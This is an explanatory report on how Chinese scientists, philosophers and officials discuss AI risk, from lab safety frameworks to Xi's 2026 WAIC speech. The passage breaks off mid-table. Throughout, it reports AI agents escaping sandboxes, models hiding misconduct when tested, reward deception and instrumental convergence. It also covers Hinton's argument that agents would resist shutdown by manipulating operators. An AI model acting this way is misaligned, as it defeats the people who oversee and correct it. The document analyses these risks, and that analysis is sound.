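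Gong Ke (龚克), a well-known scientist, seems more worried about this second mistake. He told Caixin in October 2026 that people can't demand absolute safety and stand still. The Chinese headline says that failing to develop is the greatest lack of *anquan* (不安全), a slogan that is probably persuasive partly because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Keeping up in AI may make a country more secure without making its AI any safer.

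The 45-degree rule is hard to apply because neither axis has a natural unit. Suppose a laboratory measures capability by the share of programming tasks a model completes, and safety by the share of dangerous requests it refuses. If both scores rise from 50% to 90%, the model has followed the line exactly. But on a harder programming test, the same model might have risen only from 5% to 20%, which would put it far above the line.

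Equal growth is also not enough if safety starts behind. If capability is at 60 and safety at 30, and both rise by ten points a year, the gap stays at 30. Zhou and his co-authors say that safety already lags badly, so their graph implies that safety must grow faster than capability for a while, or that work on capability must pause while safety catches up.

Zhou's laboratory has a more practical version in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The team assessed models in seven areas of risk and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. Red means that developers should suspend development or deployment. The team put every model it tested in green or yellow. Unlike the graph alone, this approach gives developers a reason to stop, and it doesn't need a common scale for safety and capability.

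The usefulness of testing still depends on what the testers look for. Xinhua Silk Road describes students at the laboratory asking models about a nonexistent "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa, and about whether a woman three months pregnant can take a certain allergy drug. These are good tests for invented facts and bad medical advice, but a model could pass them and still break out of a sandbox.

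The 2024 paper proposes three layers of safety techniques for more capable systems. First, training roughly aligns a model with human values. Second, people need tools to inspect and change the model's reasoning while it works. In the third and top layer, the model reflects on its own choices and corrects them. The plan relies more on this last layer as systems become more autonomous, so it depends most on a model checking itself when a deceptive model would be most dangerous.

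For the public, Zhou prefers an analogy to a graph. At WAIC in July 2026, he told The Paper, a Chinese news site in Shanghai, that people used to see development and safety as a tug of war, but he now compares them to climbing a mountain. He said climbers must make sure of every foothold, and can't ignore danger to reach the top or stop moving for the sake of safety. Like Hinton, he also compared AI to a tiger cub.

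Real climbers stop, and sometimes turn back, when they can't find a safe foothold. Zhou didn't mention this, and went on to praise China's leaders for consistently balancing development and safety.

### Zhang Bo: out of control while still crude

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Zhang Bo told the internet conference in Wuzhen that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Zhang, who helped to found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached their own. Logogram has published an English translation of the speech.

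Zhang used "lose control" more loosely than people who fear superintelligence do. Nobody can fully predict or explain what a neural network will do, and a tiny change to a photograph can make one mistake a panda for a gibbon, but the network's owner can still switch it off. His warning is therefore about unreliable machines, and applies as much to a hospital scanner as to a future AGI.

His second argument is more troubling because it describes a problem that better engineering may not remove. He said that people who want intelligent machines can't make them obey completely and must allow them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". A program that follows a fixed list of steps is easy to control, but it can only solve problems its author already knows how to solve. Someone who asks an AI to find a new drug or a hidden software flaw has to let it choose the steps.

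People can give a machine freedom in some things without giving it freedom in everything. A chess program chooses its own moves but can't change the rules, because it can't act on anything outside the board. But useful agents work on computers connected to the rest of the world, where the rules are much easier to get around.

Zhang wanted accidents and deliberate misuse handled differently. He thought strict testing, and supervision from research through to use, would reduce accidents, while misuse called for laws and public pressure. In 2022 he considered deepfake fraud already a serious problem but dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. Three years later, Zhang Yaqin warned Chinese scientists about that use of AI.

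Zhang Bo sees dangers beyond crude systems and has warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Wu Hequan: likely words, no perception

Wu told China Economic Times that AI makes mistakes because large models rely mainly on statistics to generate the most probable output. He said they lack real perception and understanding of the physical world and are prone to hallucinations. China Daily published excerpts from the interview in English on 1 March in *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

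This is broadly right as a description of the mechanism. A language model gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next, then picks one and repeats. But developers also train models by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks accept, which changes the probabilities. The most probable word therefore isn't necessarily the most common one in the books and websites used to train the model.

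Knowing that a model calculates likely outputs also doesn't show how much it can do. Zhou gave an example at a forum in Shanghai on 12 September 2026. In the Chinese text of his speech, *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (2026), he said that 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof of existence and smoothness for the Navier–Stokes equations, which date from 1827 and describe how liquids and gases move. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars each. Zhou added that the institute had not yet finally confirmed the proof, and he said only that AI was getting close to an answer. If the proof holds, a system that calculates likely outputs will have found something that mathematicians had failed to find for nearly 200 years.

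Wu has a better case on the physical world. Huang Hai (2026) reports in *WAIC大咖说* that, two months before the speech, Zhou told Chinese reporters that even the best model could not reproduce the results of a paper from a top scientific journal when researchers gave it all the references and data. Huang Tiejun told reporters in June that robots still need a general model of the world and that work on one is at an early stage. He still expected robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years.

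AI can be dangerous without understanding anything, for example by crashing a power grid, and a system that understood people perfectly might do them no harm. Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told TMTPost in October 2026 that AI doesn't have to become conscious before it betrays people. He called loss of control certain and unavoidable. His company sells protection against such threats, but his point about consciousness is sound, since the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot needed only a task and a gap in the barriers meant to contain it.

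Wu thinks AI systems call for caution even though they understand poorly. He praised agents for learning from practice and using outside tools, which help with some weaknesses of language models, but warned that agents may exceed their authority, absorb false information or give hackers a way into other systems. He recommended that operators limit each agent's permissions and record everything it does. Users could ask an agent to propose a plan and make the final decision themselves.

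One of his measures would start agents on simple, low-risk tasks and give them more authority as they earned trust, as a good employer does with a new employee. This fits careless agents much better than deceptive ones, because it should reveal incompetence but could end up giving a deceptive agent the most authority. Deceptive agents are also the weak point of Yao's benchmarks.

### Zhang Hongjiang: the end of work

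Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of BAAI and is now a partner at the investment firm Source Code Capital. At a conference in December 2025, he said that earlier technological revolutions destroyed some jobs and created more, but that superintelligence "is fundamentally eliminating work itself". TMTPost's *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (2025) reported this in English.

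He reasoned that displaced workers used to move to jobs that needed more thought, from farms to factories and then to offices. AI now replaces thinking, so it can take the new jobs as well. He named lorry drivers, office workers, journalists and junior analysts among those at risk. He also expected "super individuals" to build billion-dollar companies alone, which would widen the gap between rich and poor. He discussed remedies including a basic income, new taxes and investment accounts for children.

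This account is gloomier than that of Zhang Yaqin, who expects the same change to bring a two-day week, and it may be too simple. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. For the same reason, people could keep some work even if AI did everything better, as long as computing power was scarce. But their wages might be too low to live on, so a society might need a basic income even if Zhang were wrong about work disappearing.

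Forecasts of this kind have failed before. Zhou told The Paper that Geoffrey Hinton predicted in about 2015 that radiologists would lose their jobs within five years, and later admitted he was wrong. Zhou thinks Hinton overestimated how fast the technology would advance and underestimated how closely it is tied to social institutions. Zhang's forecast is also hard to reconcile with his advice to students. He told them to rely on curiosity and creativity because AI can't replicate these, but a superintelligence that lacked creativity would be unlikely to put an end to work.

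He was more alarmed in September 2026, when Cheng Cheng of Yicai interviewed him in Chinese at a forum in Singapore. He had helped draft the IDAIS red lines in 2024 and now feared that AI had already crossed some of them. He wanted countries to set up joint supervision because he thought no company or government could be relied on to restrain itself. He said national interests should give way when human survival is at risk.

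He also recalled a question from the first IDAIS meeting about how much of the research money for nuclear power stations goes into safety. Cheng guessed 95%. Nobody in the interview gave the true figure, so the guess doesn't help to set a budget for AI, but it makes Zhang Yaqin's 10% look small. The English version, Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), uses "security" in its headline, but "safety" would better suit a danger that comes from the model itself.

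### Too weak, too strong or badly used

The July 2026 escape, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, alarmed Zhang Hongjiang. Each of these scientists' theories of danger can explain it. If the danger is that AI is too weak, the models escaped because they did not understand that the sandbox was a limit they should respect. If it is that AI is too strong, they escaped because they were capable enough to find a way out. If it is that people use AI badly, the fault lies with the staff who ran a dangerous test in an insecure environment.

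The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the problem is that AI is too weak, research to improve it is part of the solution, and Gong's fear of standing still makes sense. If the problem is that AI is too strong, the same research makes things worse, and Huang's decision to sign the letter was sounder than his talk of shields. If the problem is misuse or carelessness, laws and training matter most. Chen Xiaoping, the roboticist, told the Beijing forum in July that society's understanding of AI lags far behind the technology and that this gap makes the other risks worse, according to China News Service.

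Accidents caused by models' weakness should become rarer as models improve, while accidents caused by their strength should become more common or more serious. Some accounts from Chinese experts, including Zhang Yaqin's editorial for Chinese scientists, point to strength. Dong Yinpeng (董胤蓬), an AI safety researcher at Tsinghua, said in July 2026 that the danger was spreading from people who misuse AI to AI that actively deceives people, according to DeepTech, a Chinese technology outlet. But people also use far more agents than they did a year ago and give them more to do, so the number of incidents would probably have risen even if each agent had become a little safer.

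Zhang Hongjiang divides the risks differently, into misuse by bad people, systems with malicious designs, and systems that cause harm nobody intended or expected. The last worries him most. He told Yicai that such a model can plan its own behaviour but is unaware of the risk. More capability would make it safer only if its judgement improved at least as fast as its skill.

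## Philosophers, historians and writers who warn about AI

Most of the scientists argue about how to make powerful AI safe. China's historians and philosophers more often ask whether anyone should build it, and what purpose people would have if it worked perfectly. They write mainly for other scholars, though some have also made their case in newspapers and public lectures.

### Jiang Xiaoyuan: why raise the tiger?

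Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, accepts the label "technological pessimist". On 8 July 2017 he debated AI with two scientists before more than 300 people at a public lecture series run by Wenhui Bao, a Shanghai daily. The newspaper published a page on the debate on 18 July and directed readers to a recording on Ximalaya, an audio app. The attendance is the only firm figure for how many people the debate reached.

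He began with jobs, observing that AI experts usually say new technology creates new work but also predict that AI will be able to do more than 90% of jobs. He asked whether the 90% included these new jobs. He thought mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity.

The last step does not follow from unemployment alone. In 2015 Jiang had described a more direct route, in which AI matches people and then far surpasses them within two to 30 years, depending on the forecast. He said that if people lost control (失控), the loss would start in the first stage and be complete by the second.

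Jiang compared AI to a tiger that people keep feeding because it is still small. Zhang Yaqin hopes to make the tiger obedient, but Jiang wanted people to decide whether to keep a tiger before raising it. After Wei Hui (危辉), a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, listed the dangers of driverless cars on a slide, Jiang asked what he would do about them. Wei answered that scientists' understanding of the harm was still shallow, so they would keep developing the technology. When Jiang asked whether that was a problem, Wei agreed that it was.

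Lin Longnian (林龙年), a brain researcher at East China Normal University, said there was a 50% chance that people would wipe out the machines and a 50% chance that the machines would wipe out people. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should build them.

Lin answered that if China stopped, American and British scientists would carry on, and China would be as weak as it was a century ago, when stronger countries attacked it. Jiang conceded most of this. He pointed out that Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously because Germany might build one first, and later signed a manifesto against nuclear weapons. Jiang's book 今天让科学做什么 ("What should we let science do today?") sorts science and technology into four types, and he placed AI among those that are controversial but unavoidable for now. He said China should approach military AI in the same spirit as it once approached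 building its own nuclear weapons.

This concession leaves little of his demand to stop some technologies "at the source", because it exempts the one he was warning about. It also allows military AI, where secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. Jiang's more modest practical advice was that local governments should not encourage factories to install robots merely to cut costs. A personnel manager from a Hangzhou solar-panel factory told him that robot arms had helped cut one workshop from more than 300 people to 80. Jiang replied that people without work might become creative or use their unlimited free time to build up resentment.

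That day in 2017, Wei suggested a law against modelling human consciousness, like the laws on cloning. Jiang added that an AI with bad intentions might deliberately fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, to avoid alarming anyone. His remark was speculation then, but it now looks prescient, because by January 2026 Zeng was telling readers of People's Daily that leading models hide misconduct when they detect that they are being tested.

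Wei's technical reassurances have held up less well. In his lecture, which Wenhui Bao (2017) printed on 19 July, he said a computer would certainly crash if given a school word problem: a cage holds chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 30 legs, so how many of each are there? Any current chatbot can answer that there are five of each. Wei's broader point, that the dangers were distant because the machines were stupid, is now much less convincing.

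Jiang also draws on science fiction, which he thinks Western writers use to question current research. Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), a philosopher at Fudan, objects to this kind of evidence. In *阐释的偏差* ("Distorted interpretation"), an article for a Chinese academic journal, he argues that films give AI human bodies and abilities it does not have, and so cause needless hopes and panic. He is right that a robot with a face is a poor guide to the technology. But the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments had no bodies, so films may have led people to look for the danger in robots rather than in software.

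### Zhao Tingyang: only a machine with a self is deadly

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is less worried about jobs. Ding introduced a translation of one of Zhao's long essays in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of his English newsletter. The title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the risks of AI a famous subject in the West. Ding quotes a professor of political philosophy who called Zhao "very influential" in China. Zhao also wrote a short book on AI in Chinese, 人工智能的神话或悲歌. Zhou's English review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, lists it as 155 pages, published in 2022 by the Commercial Press, a leading publisher.

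Another of his essays, which also exists in English translation, sets out the argument most fully:

1. Modern people believe they may decide for themselves what a human being is. AI and gene editing take this belief to its conclusion by trying to make a new kind of being.
2. Ability does not make a machine dangerous, because people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness.
3. A machine with self-awareness and free will could do any evil that people can. God could afford to create free beings because he remained infinitely stronger than they were, but people would be creating something stronger than themselves.
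4. What is reasonable for each individual may be unreasonable for humanity, so the danger alone will not make people stop.

Zhao concludes that trying to create such a machine is irrational, however rationally people go about it. He thought humanity was safe "for the time being", because a computer cannot become self-aware just by getting faster. He draws an analogy with the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a mathematical statement that refers to its own unprovability. In Zhao's account, Gödel had to impose this self-reference on mathematics from outside, and scientists would similarly have to implant self-awareness in a machine.

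The comparison doesn't work because Gödel showed that ordinary arithmetic can already express statements about itself. Computer programs can also examine and rewrite their own code. This removes Zhao's reason for thinking that consciousness could not arise unless somebody put it there, though it doesn't prove that a machine could be conscious.

Another of his examples is now out of date. He wrote that a machine asked for the last digit of pi would calculate for ever, because it lacks the human ability to leave an impossible question alone. Chatbots now reply that there is no last digit. He also expected AI to answer questions such as the Riemann hypothesis one day, but said this would be computing, not thinking, because people had already contributed the thought. That distinction is hard to maintain if a machine finds a proof that people have long failed to find.

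The second premise matters most, and the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot is evidence against it, because the agent got around its restrictions without needing a self. Zhao could reply that staff ended that run, and that only a being with purposes of its own would be a mortal threat. But a very capable system might resist correction simply because correction would stop it from finishing its task. The advances of 2025 and 2026 have therefore weakened Zhao's theory. Because that theory was his reason for thinking there was still time, they have also made his warning more urgent.

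Ding lists three safeguards that Zhao proposed against superintelligence. Two of them are practically limitless energy, so that people and machines need not compete for it, and a kind of bomb inside the AI that destroys it if it tries to change its own program. Limitless energy would deal with the weakness in Huang Tiejun's argument about food and electricity, though machines might still compete for land or metals. An AI could get around the bomb by writing a new program instead of changing its own.

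The third safeguard is *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), the political theory for which Zhao is best known, which imagines the world as one political community with no outsiders. It is the only one of the three that addresses his fourth premise, because countries in one community would have less reason to race each other. It would also take by far the longest to achieve, and Zhao would need it in place before superintelligence arrived.

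### A contract with something stronger

In 2026 Zhao recommended a book on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰), a philosopher at Fudan, in unusually gloomy terms. He called it timely and of great value, but warned that every strategy for dealing with superintelligence has shortcomings and may not work. He hoped that time would "be willing to wait for humanity". His comment appears in English in *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), an announcement from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Yang is a researcher. The announcement calls the book one of the few Chinese monographs to treat the subject systematically.

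In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, published in the leading Chinese journal 中国社会科学 (Social Sciences in China), Yang Qingfeng (2025) argues that AI changes in kind as it advances from narrow tools to AGI to superintelligence. He thinks many people wrongly imagine that it remains a tool throughout. In his account, AI stops being a tool when it becomes an agent, then becomes something that has knowledge of its own, and eventually becomes a new kind of being that people have to treat as an "other".

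Yang fears a superintelligence's "autonomous logic" rather than malice. It might accept human goals and pursue them without limit until it had reset civilisation. Zeng describes the same danger with the example of a computer that eliminates people to finish a calculation. Unlike Zhao's warning, Yang's does not depend on the machine rebelling, so the recent cases of agents that pushed through obstacles to complete a task support it.

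Yang thinks technical methods such as alignment have inherent limits, and wants to add an "ethical intelligent compact", a contract for mutual benefit in which neither side is the master. He also proposes an ideal artificial agent named after *fenggu* (风骨, "wind and bone"), a classical Chinese term for strength of character and style. In July 2026 he and 11 co-writers wrote about the subject for a policy audience in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Chinese report by Fudan for a forum at WAIC.

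People keep contracts partly because courts, customers or neighbours can punish them for cheating, but nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking one. If the superintelligence already cared about people, a contract would add little.

Wang and Ma, two philosophers at Xiamen University, are more hopeful. Their Chinese article *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* uses evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that people and intelligent machines could live together peacefully. Game theory explains how selfish parties can learn to cooperate, typically when they meet repeatedly and each can help or hurt the other. These conditions may hold for machines about as strong as people, but probably not for a machine that needed nothing from anyone.

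Speakers at a 2025 forum on superintelligence at Fudan disagreed about whether machines would have dangerous goals in the first place. According to Fudan University's English account, one speaker, Rhee, argued that goals come from a being's lived experience, not from abstract programming, and that a body and its surroundings would limit any superintelligence. Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀), who teaches at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Marxism, listed four ways in which alignment can fail:

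- **Defective training models.** The system learns from a flawed model of what people want.
- **Reward deception.** It finds a way to collect the reward without doing the job.
- **Wrong generalisation.** It behaves well in training but carries the wrong goal into new situations.
- **Instrumental convergence.** Very different goals lead it to the same means, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off.

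Yan's list explains how Yang's "autonomous logic" could work. It also partly answers Rhee, since none of the four items requires the machine to want things in the human sense.

### If the machines behave

Other writers worry about what AI will do to people even if it stays under human control. Wang Xingfu (汪行福), a philosopher at Fudan, asked in May 2023 whether GPT empowers people or is a trap in which they dethrone themselves. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, a short Chinese essay for a magazine's roundtable, Wang (2023) reasoned that civilisation rests on natural language, which until now only human brains could produce, so a machine that also produces it could change civilisation's foundation.

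Wang's essay also reports critics' complaints that GPT invents facts and cannot reflect on what it writes. These flaws make it poorly suited to take over from people, but people can still hand their authority to it. Zeng made a similar point when he said that loss of control happens once people want to give up responsibility. By March 2025, when Wang published a follow-up essay, offices and hospitals in China were using DeepSeek's models. He wrote that the company had educated the whole population about AI on an unprecedented scale.

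Jiang took the worry about identity further, telling a listener in 2017 that if people merged with machines, somebody might implant false memories in them and they would no longer know who they were. He said such a merger might just be a gentle way of eliminating humanity.

*The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, a Chinese journal article by the philosophers Wang and Zhang of Dalian University of Technology, starts from the principle that people should not do everything that science makes possible. Wang and Zhang want to protect natural human instincts, social justice and the transmission of culture, and to ensure that "people have human uses" (人有人的用处). The phrase is also the Chinese title of a 1950 book by Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics. Zhang Yaqin's two-day week does not address this concern about usefulness, because people with enough money and free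 time may still want to be needed.

Chen Yun (陈云), a political scientist at Fudan, is concerned about concentrated power. In *AI 时代的数智治理*, a Chinese article for a science journal, Chen warns of "technological feudalism", an economy in which the owners of digital platforms resemble lords and everyone else depends on them. Chen rejects both utopian and doomsday stories and ends with a "humanist manifesto" that calls for a new Renaissance. The proposals concern human agency, Eastern wisdom, education, deeper reflection and global cooperation, but none directly takes power away from platform owners.

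A Marxist can answer that ownership is the real problem. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, a Chinese article for scholars, argues that AI's benefits and risks all come from how it is used, which the mode of production ultimately determines. This explains why a company might replace workers without caring what becomes of them. It doesn't explain why a model might deceive its testers, which could happen in a laboratory with any kind of owner. Ending the pursuit of profit wouldn't end the race either, because Lin's case for continuing was about national weakness.

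### Bolder questions, vaguer limits

Writers outside computer science question the goal more openly than most of the scientists, but they are less specific about limits. Zhao calls the quest irrational without saying who should halt it, and Jiang would stop dangerous technologies at the source but allow AI. Among the scientists, Zeng told Shen in 2023 that AI governance had become a compulsory exam question rather than an optional one, and he supported a pause with a stated length and threshold, GPT-4. Zhou Bowen's laboratory has defined test results that should make developers suspend work.

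Wang and Zhang of Dalian come closest to proposing a procedure. They call for an assessment before a decision, adjustable controls during development and regular pauses for reflection. Their plan resembles Xue's agile governance, except that they first ask whether a project should exist. That step would matter only if someone had the authority to reject a project.

The scientists probably also have more influence on the public. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes them as among the most prominent and authoritative Chinese voices on what AI means for society that a moderately interested layperson will have heard. Jiang had a newspaper page and spoke to a full hall, but most of the philosophers' arguments appeared in journals that few people outside universities read.

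## The World Artificial Intelligence Conference as a stage for warnings

The annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai gives scientists who worry about AI a much larger platform than a journal. Yao, Zeng, Zhang Yaqin and Xue have all spoken there, as have Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2026 President Xi opened the conference and called for measures against loss of control (失控). But Shanghai founded WAIC to promote the AI industry. Companies go there to sell robots, and the Chinese government uses it to win over developing countries. The same warning might reach a head of state, a hall of specialists or a few dozen guests, depending on where in the conference someone gives it.

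### From industrial fair to summit

*Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces WAIC to a 2017 national plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai drew up its own measures within months and held the first conference in 2018, with backing from central government bodies. In its plan for 2019 to 2021, the city listed WAIC among the "hub-type innovation platforms" that would gather resources from around the world. The commercial purpose was still evident in July 2025, when China Daily (2025), writing in English for foreign readers, called WAIC Shanghai's "branded event" and connected it with "industrial leaps".

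Officials mentioned risk from the start, but only mildly. In a letter to the 2018 conference, Xi called AI a development opportunity that would raise "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance. Business leaders were among the best-known speakers in the early years. In 2019 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, debated the future of AI on stage with Elon Musk.

The conference later took on a diplomatic role, producing a Shanghai Declaration on AI governance in 2024 and a 13-point action plan in 2025. The plan called for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, shared information about threats, and more research on making models interpretable. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an English-language newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, notes that the plan was issued under WAIC's name, not directly by the central government, and named no body to carry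 it out.

WAIC has several parts, and people hear quite different things in each.

| Part of the conference | Who speaks, and to whom | What they tell the audience about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opening ceremony | Leaders, to foreign delegations and, through state media, the public | AI must stay under human control |
| Main forum and plenaries | Famous scientists and officials, to delegates | General warnings, some of them stark |
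| Smaller forums | Specialists, to other specialists and companies | Detailed arguments, but only in the minority of forums about safety |
| Closed meetings | Experts, to invited guests | Loss of control, and how to test for it |
| Exhibition | Companies, to buyers and the public | Mostly products |

The conference has more than a hundred smaller forums, and Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS (2026), reported up to 140 in 2026. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, only one more than in 2024, so official attention to the subject was growing faster than its share of the programme.

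WAIC also claims that its online audience grew from about 253 million viewers in 2020 to more than 2 billion by 2024, according to figures Thome cites. China has about 1.4 billion people, so the later figure probably counts views rather than people, and someone who watched five short clips may be counted five times.

### 2024: the premier comes, and scientists discuss extinction next day

In July 2024 Li Qiang became the first premier to attend the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. At the opening ceremony, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, announced a declaration that called for both promoting AI development and maintaining AI safety.

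Scientists were much more specific on 5 July at the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, which Concordia AI hosted and later described in English (Concordia AI, 2024). Zhang Yaqin named loss of control, misuse, the dangers of robots and existential risk from AGI. Zeng explained why AI needs red lines and why systems that evolve by themselves are hard to govern. Zhou Bowen warned of loss of control as the technology approaches what he called "SuperAI". A panel of three researchers from China and one from the United States agreed that existing alignment methods can't ensure that models are safe. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, a panelist, was particularly worried about AI that copies and improves itself.

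A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the forum, which shows that the city tolerated the subject, but it is unclear how many people in China heard the speeches. Concordia AI put the recordings on YouTube, which the authorities block on the mainland. Wenhui Bao published only one mild sentence of Yao's views that week.

### 2025: a tiger cub in the main forum

Li Qiang returned to the conference in July 2025 and said that AI's risks were drawing widespread attention and that people should always control AI. Officials published only a summary of his speech, but Concordia AI's staff, who attended, heard him discuss some of these topics in more depth. According to Geopolitechs (2025), his three suggestions were to make AI accessible to all, innovate together and govern together.

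Hinton was far blunter. On 26 July he gave a keynote on whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, reported it in English for the Shanghai financial outlet Yicai. His argument had four steps:

1. People are building AI agents to pursue goals, and an agent will want to survive and gain more control in order to achieve them.
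2. An agent cleverer than people could talk its operators out of switching it off, as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old.
3. People are therefore like someone with a tiger cub as a pet, who must either train it not to attack or get rid of it before it grows up.
4. Humanity has no way to get rid of AI, so it has to learn how to train it.

Yan Hongxiu includes the first step, "instrumental convergence", in a list of ways alignment can fail. Hinton did not explain how to train the tiger. He told Yicai in a separate interview that each country should do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results, because no country wants AI to take over. He may be too optimistic about sharing. A method that makes AI more obedient would also make it more useful to an army or a company, which might prefer to keep the method secret.

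Chinese outlets covered the speech extensively. Yicai mentioned takeover in its headline. Zhang Xinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost's English edition, called the speech a highlight of the event. NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), an English article posted on the commercial portal, opened with the claim that "urgency replaced optimism" and began its account with Hinton.

All three articles are in English, so they are weak evidence of what most people in China read. The later use of the tiger comparison in Chinese popular media is better evidence. Jiang Xiaoyuan had used it in a Shanghai lecture hall in 2017, but by the summer of 2026 it was circulating there under Hinton's name. The Toutiao write-up of Zhang Yaqin's talk-show appearance mentioned it, and Zhou Bowen made a similar comparison when speaking to The Paper. Both men used the comparison to introduce a more reassuring message.

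Hinton also met Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo (the party's 24 top officials), and a vice minister of science and technology. According to the ministry, Hinton said AI poses many safety risks and must stay under human control, a message close to the premier's. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in these meetings as well, but the official accounts do not name any particular danger.

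The warning with the most political weight may have come from Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a less famous speaker who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April. Zheng, an academician and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, spoke to the main forum mostly about the move from "model-driven" AI to "intent-driven" systems, which understand a goal and plan how to reach it. One slide dealt with safety. Zheng said that AI already shows some capacity to improve itself, and that once it is in charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies or countries that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight.

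Zheng devoted only one slide to this danger, and the public does not know whether he told the Politburo the same thing. But according to Concordia AI, this was the first time he had spoken publicly about the dangers of frontier AI. Xue raised the same danger in People's Daily a year later.

The 2025 conference also held its first plenary on safety, a three-hour session on "development and safety" that CnAISDA organised. Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told the audience that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute that helps write technical standards, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to help with chemical, biological, radiological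 or nuclear weapons.

The session also released a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had first made in December 2024. Twenty-two companies had now signed, up from 17. The new text includes a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but does not define these, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken that promise. It also drops the earlier references to agents and robots.

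Some of the same speakers had just finished a separate meeting in the city. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue were among those who signed the Shanghai Consensus, an IDAIS statement about AI that deceives people and escapes their control. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), an English list of highlights from the opening ceremony, starts with a new research centre in Shanghai that would work on international governance and "capacity building", which usually means helping poorer countries develop and use AI.

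### 2026: Xi mentions loss of control

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the Grand Halls in Shanghai. His audience included UN secretary-general António Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand.

Safety was the second of Xi's four points, after openness and innovation. It takes up roughly 8% of the Chinese text, and more than a quarter of that passage criticises countries that stretch the idea of national security. In the rest, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, so that AI always stays under human control.

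Almost at the end of his speech, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). Specialists noticed the phrase, which he used only once. He did not call for slower development. Earlier in the speech, he compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said China wants it to run both fast and steadily. The image is much more reassuring than Hinton's tiger cub because it implies that people only have to learn to manage AI, not decide whether to keep it.

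In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS explains why the word matters. Chinese leaders have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Loss of control probably refers to AI systems themselves going wrong. Xi had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but while discussing future technologies in general. The July speech is the first time he is known to have raised it about AI specifically. He may have done so earlier in private, since outsiders see only summaries of the study sessions.

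Arcesati does not think the speech proves that Xi shares safety researchers' fear of misaligned AI. The best sign that he might is his reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), because an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal pointed to a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power, which people can lose even to AI that follows instructions perfectly.

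Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, finds the position of the safety passage more telling. She writes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics. Xi had also given safety more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier. In her view, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as distant while Chinese models lagged, but they can't now that those models are approaching the frontier.

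### How the speech reached people in China

Xinhua's full text of Xi's speech was on Tencent News before one o'clock that afternoon, so anyone in China could read it within hours. But far more people see a clip or headline about a speech than read it, and the shorter versions treated the new phrase differently.

| Version | Language and audience | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, full text, 17 July | Chinese, general readers | Once, near the end |
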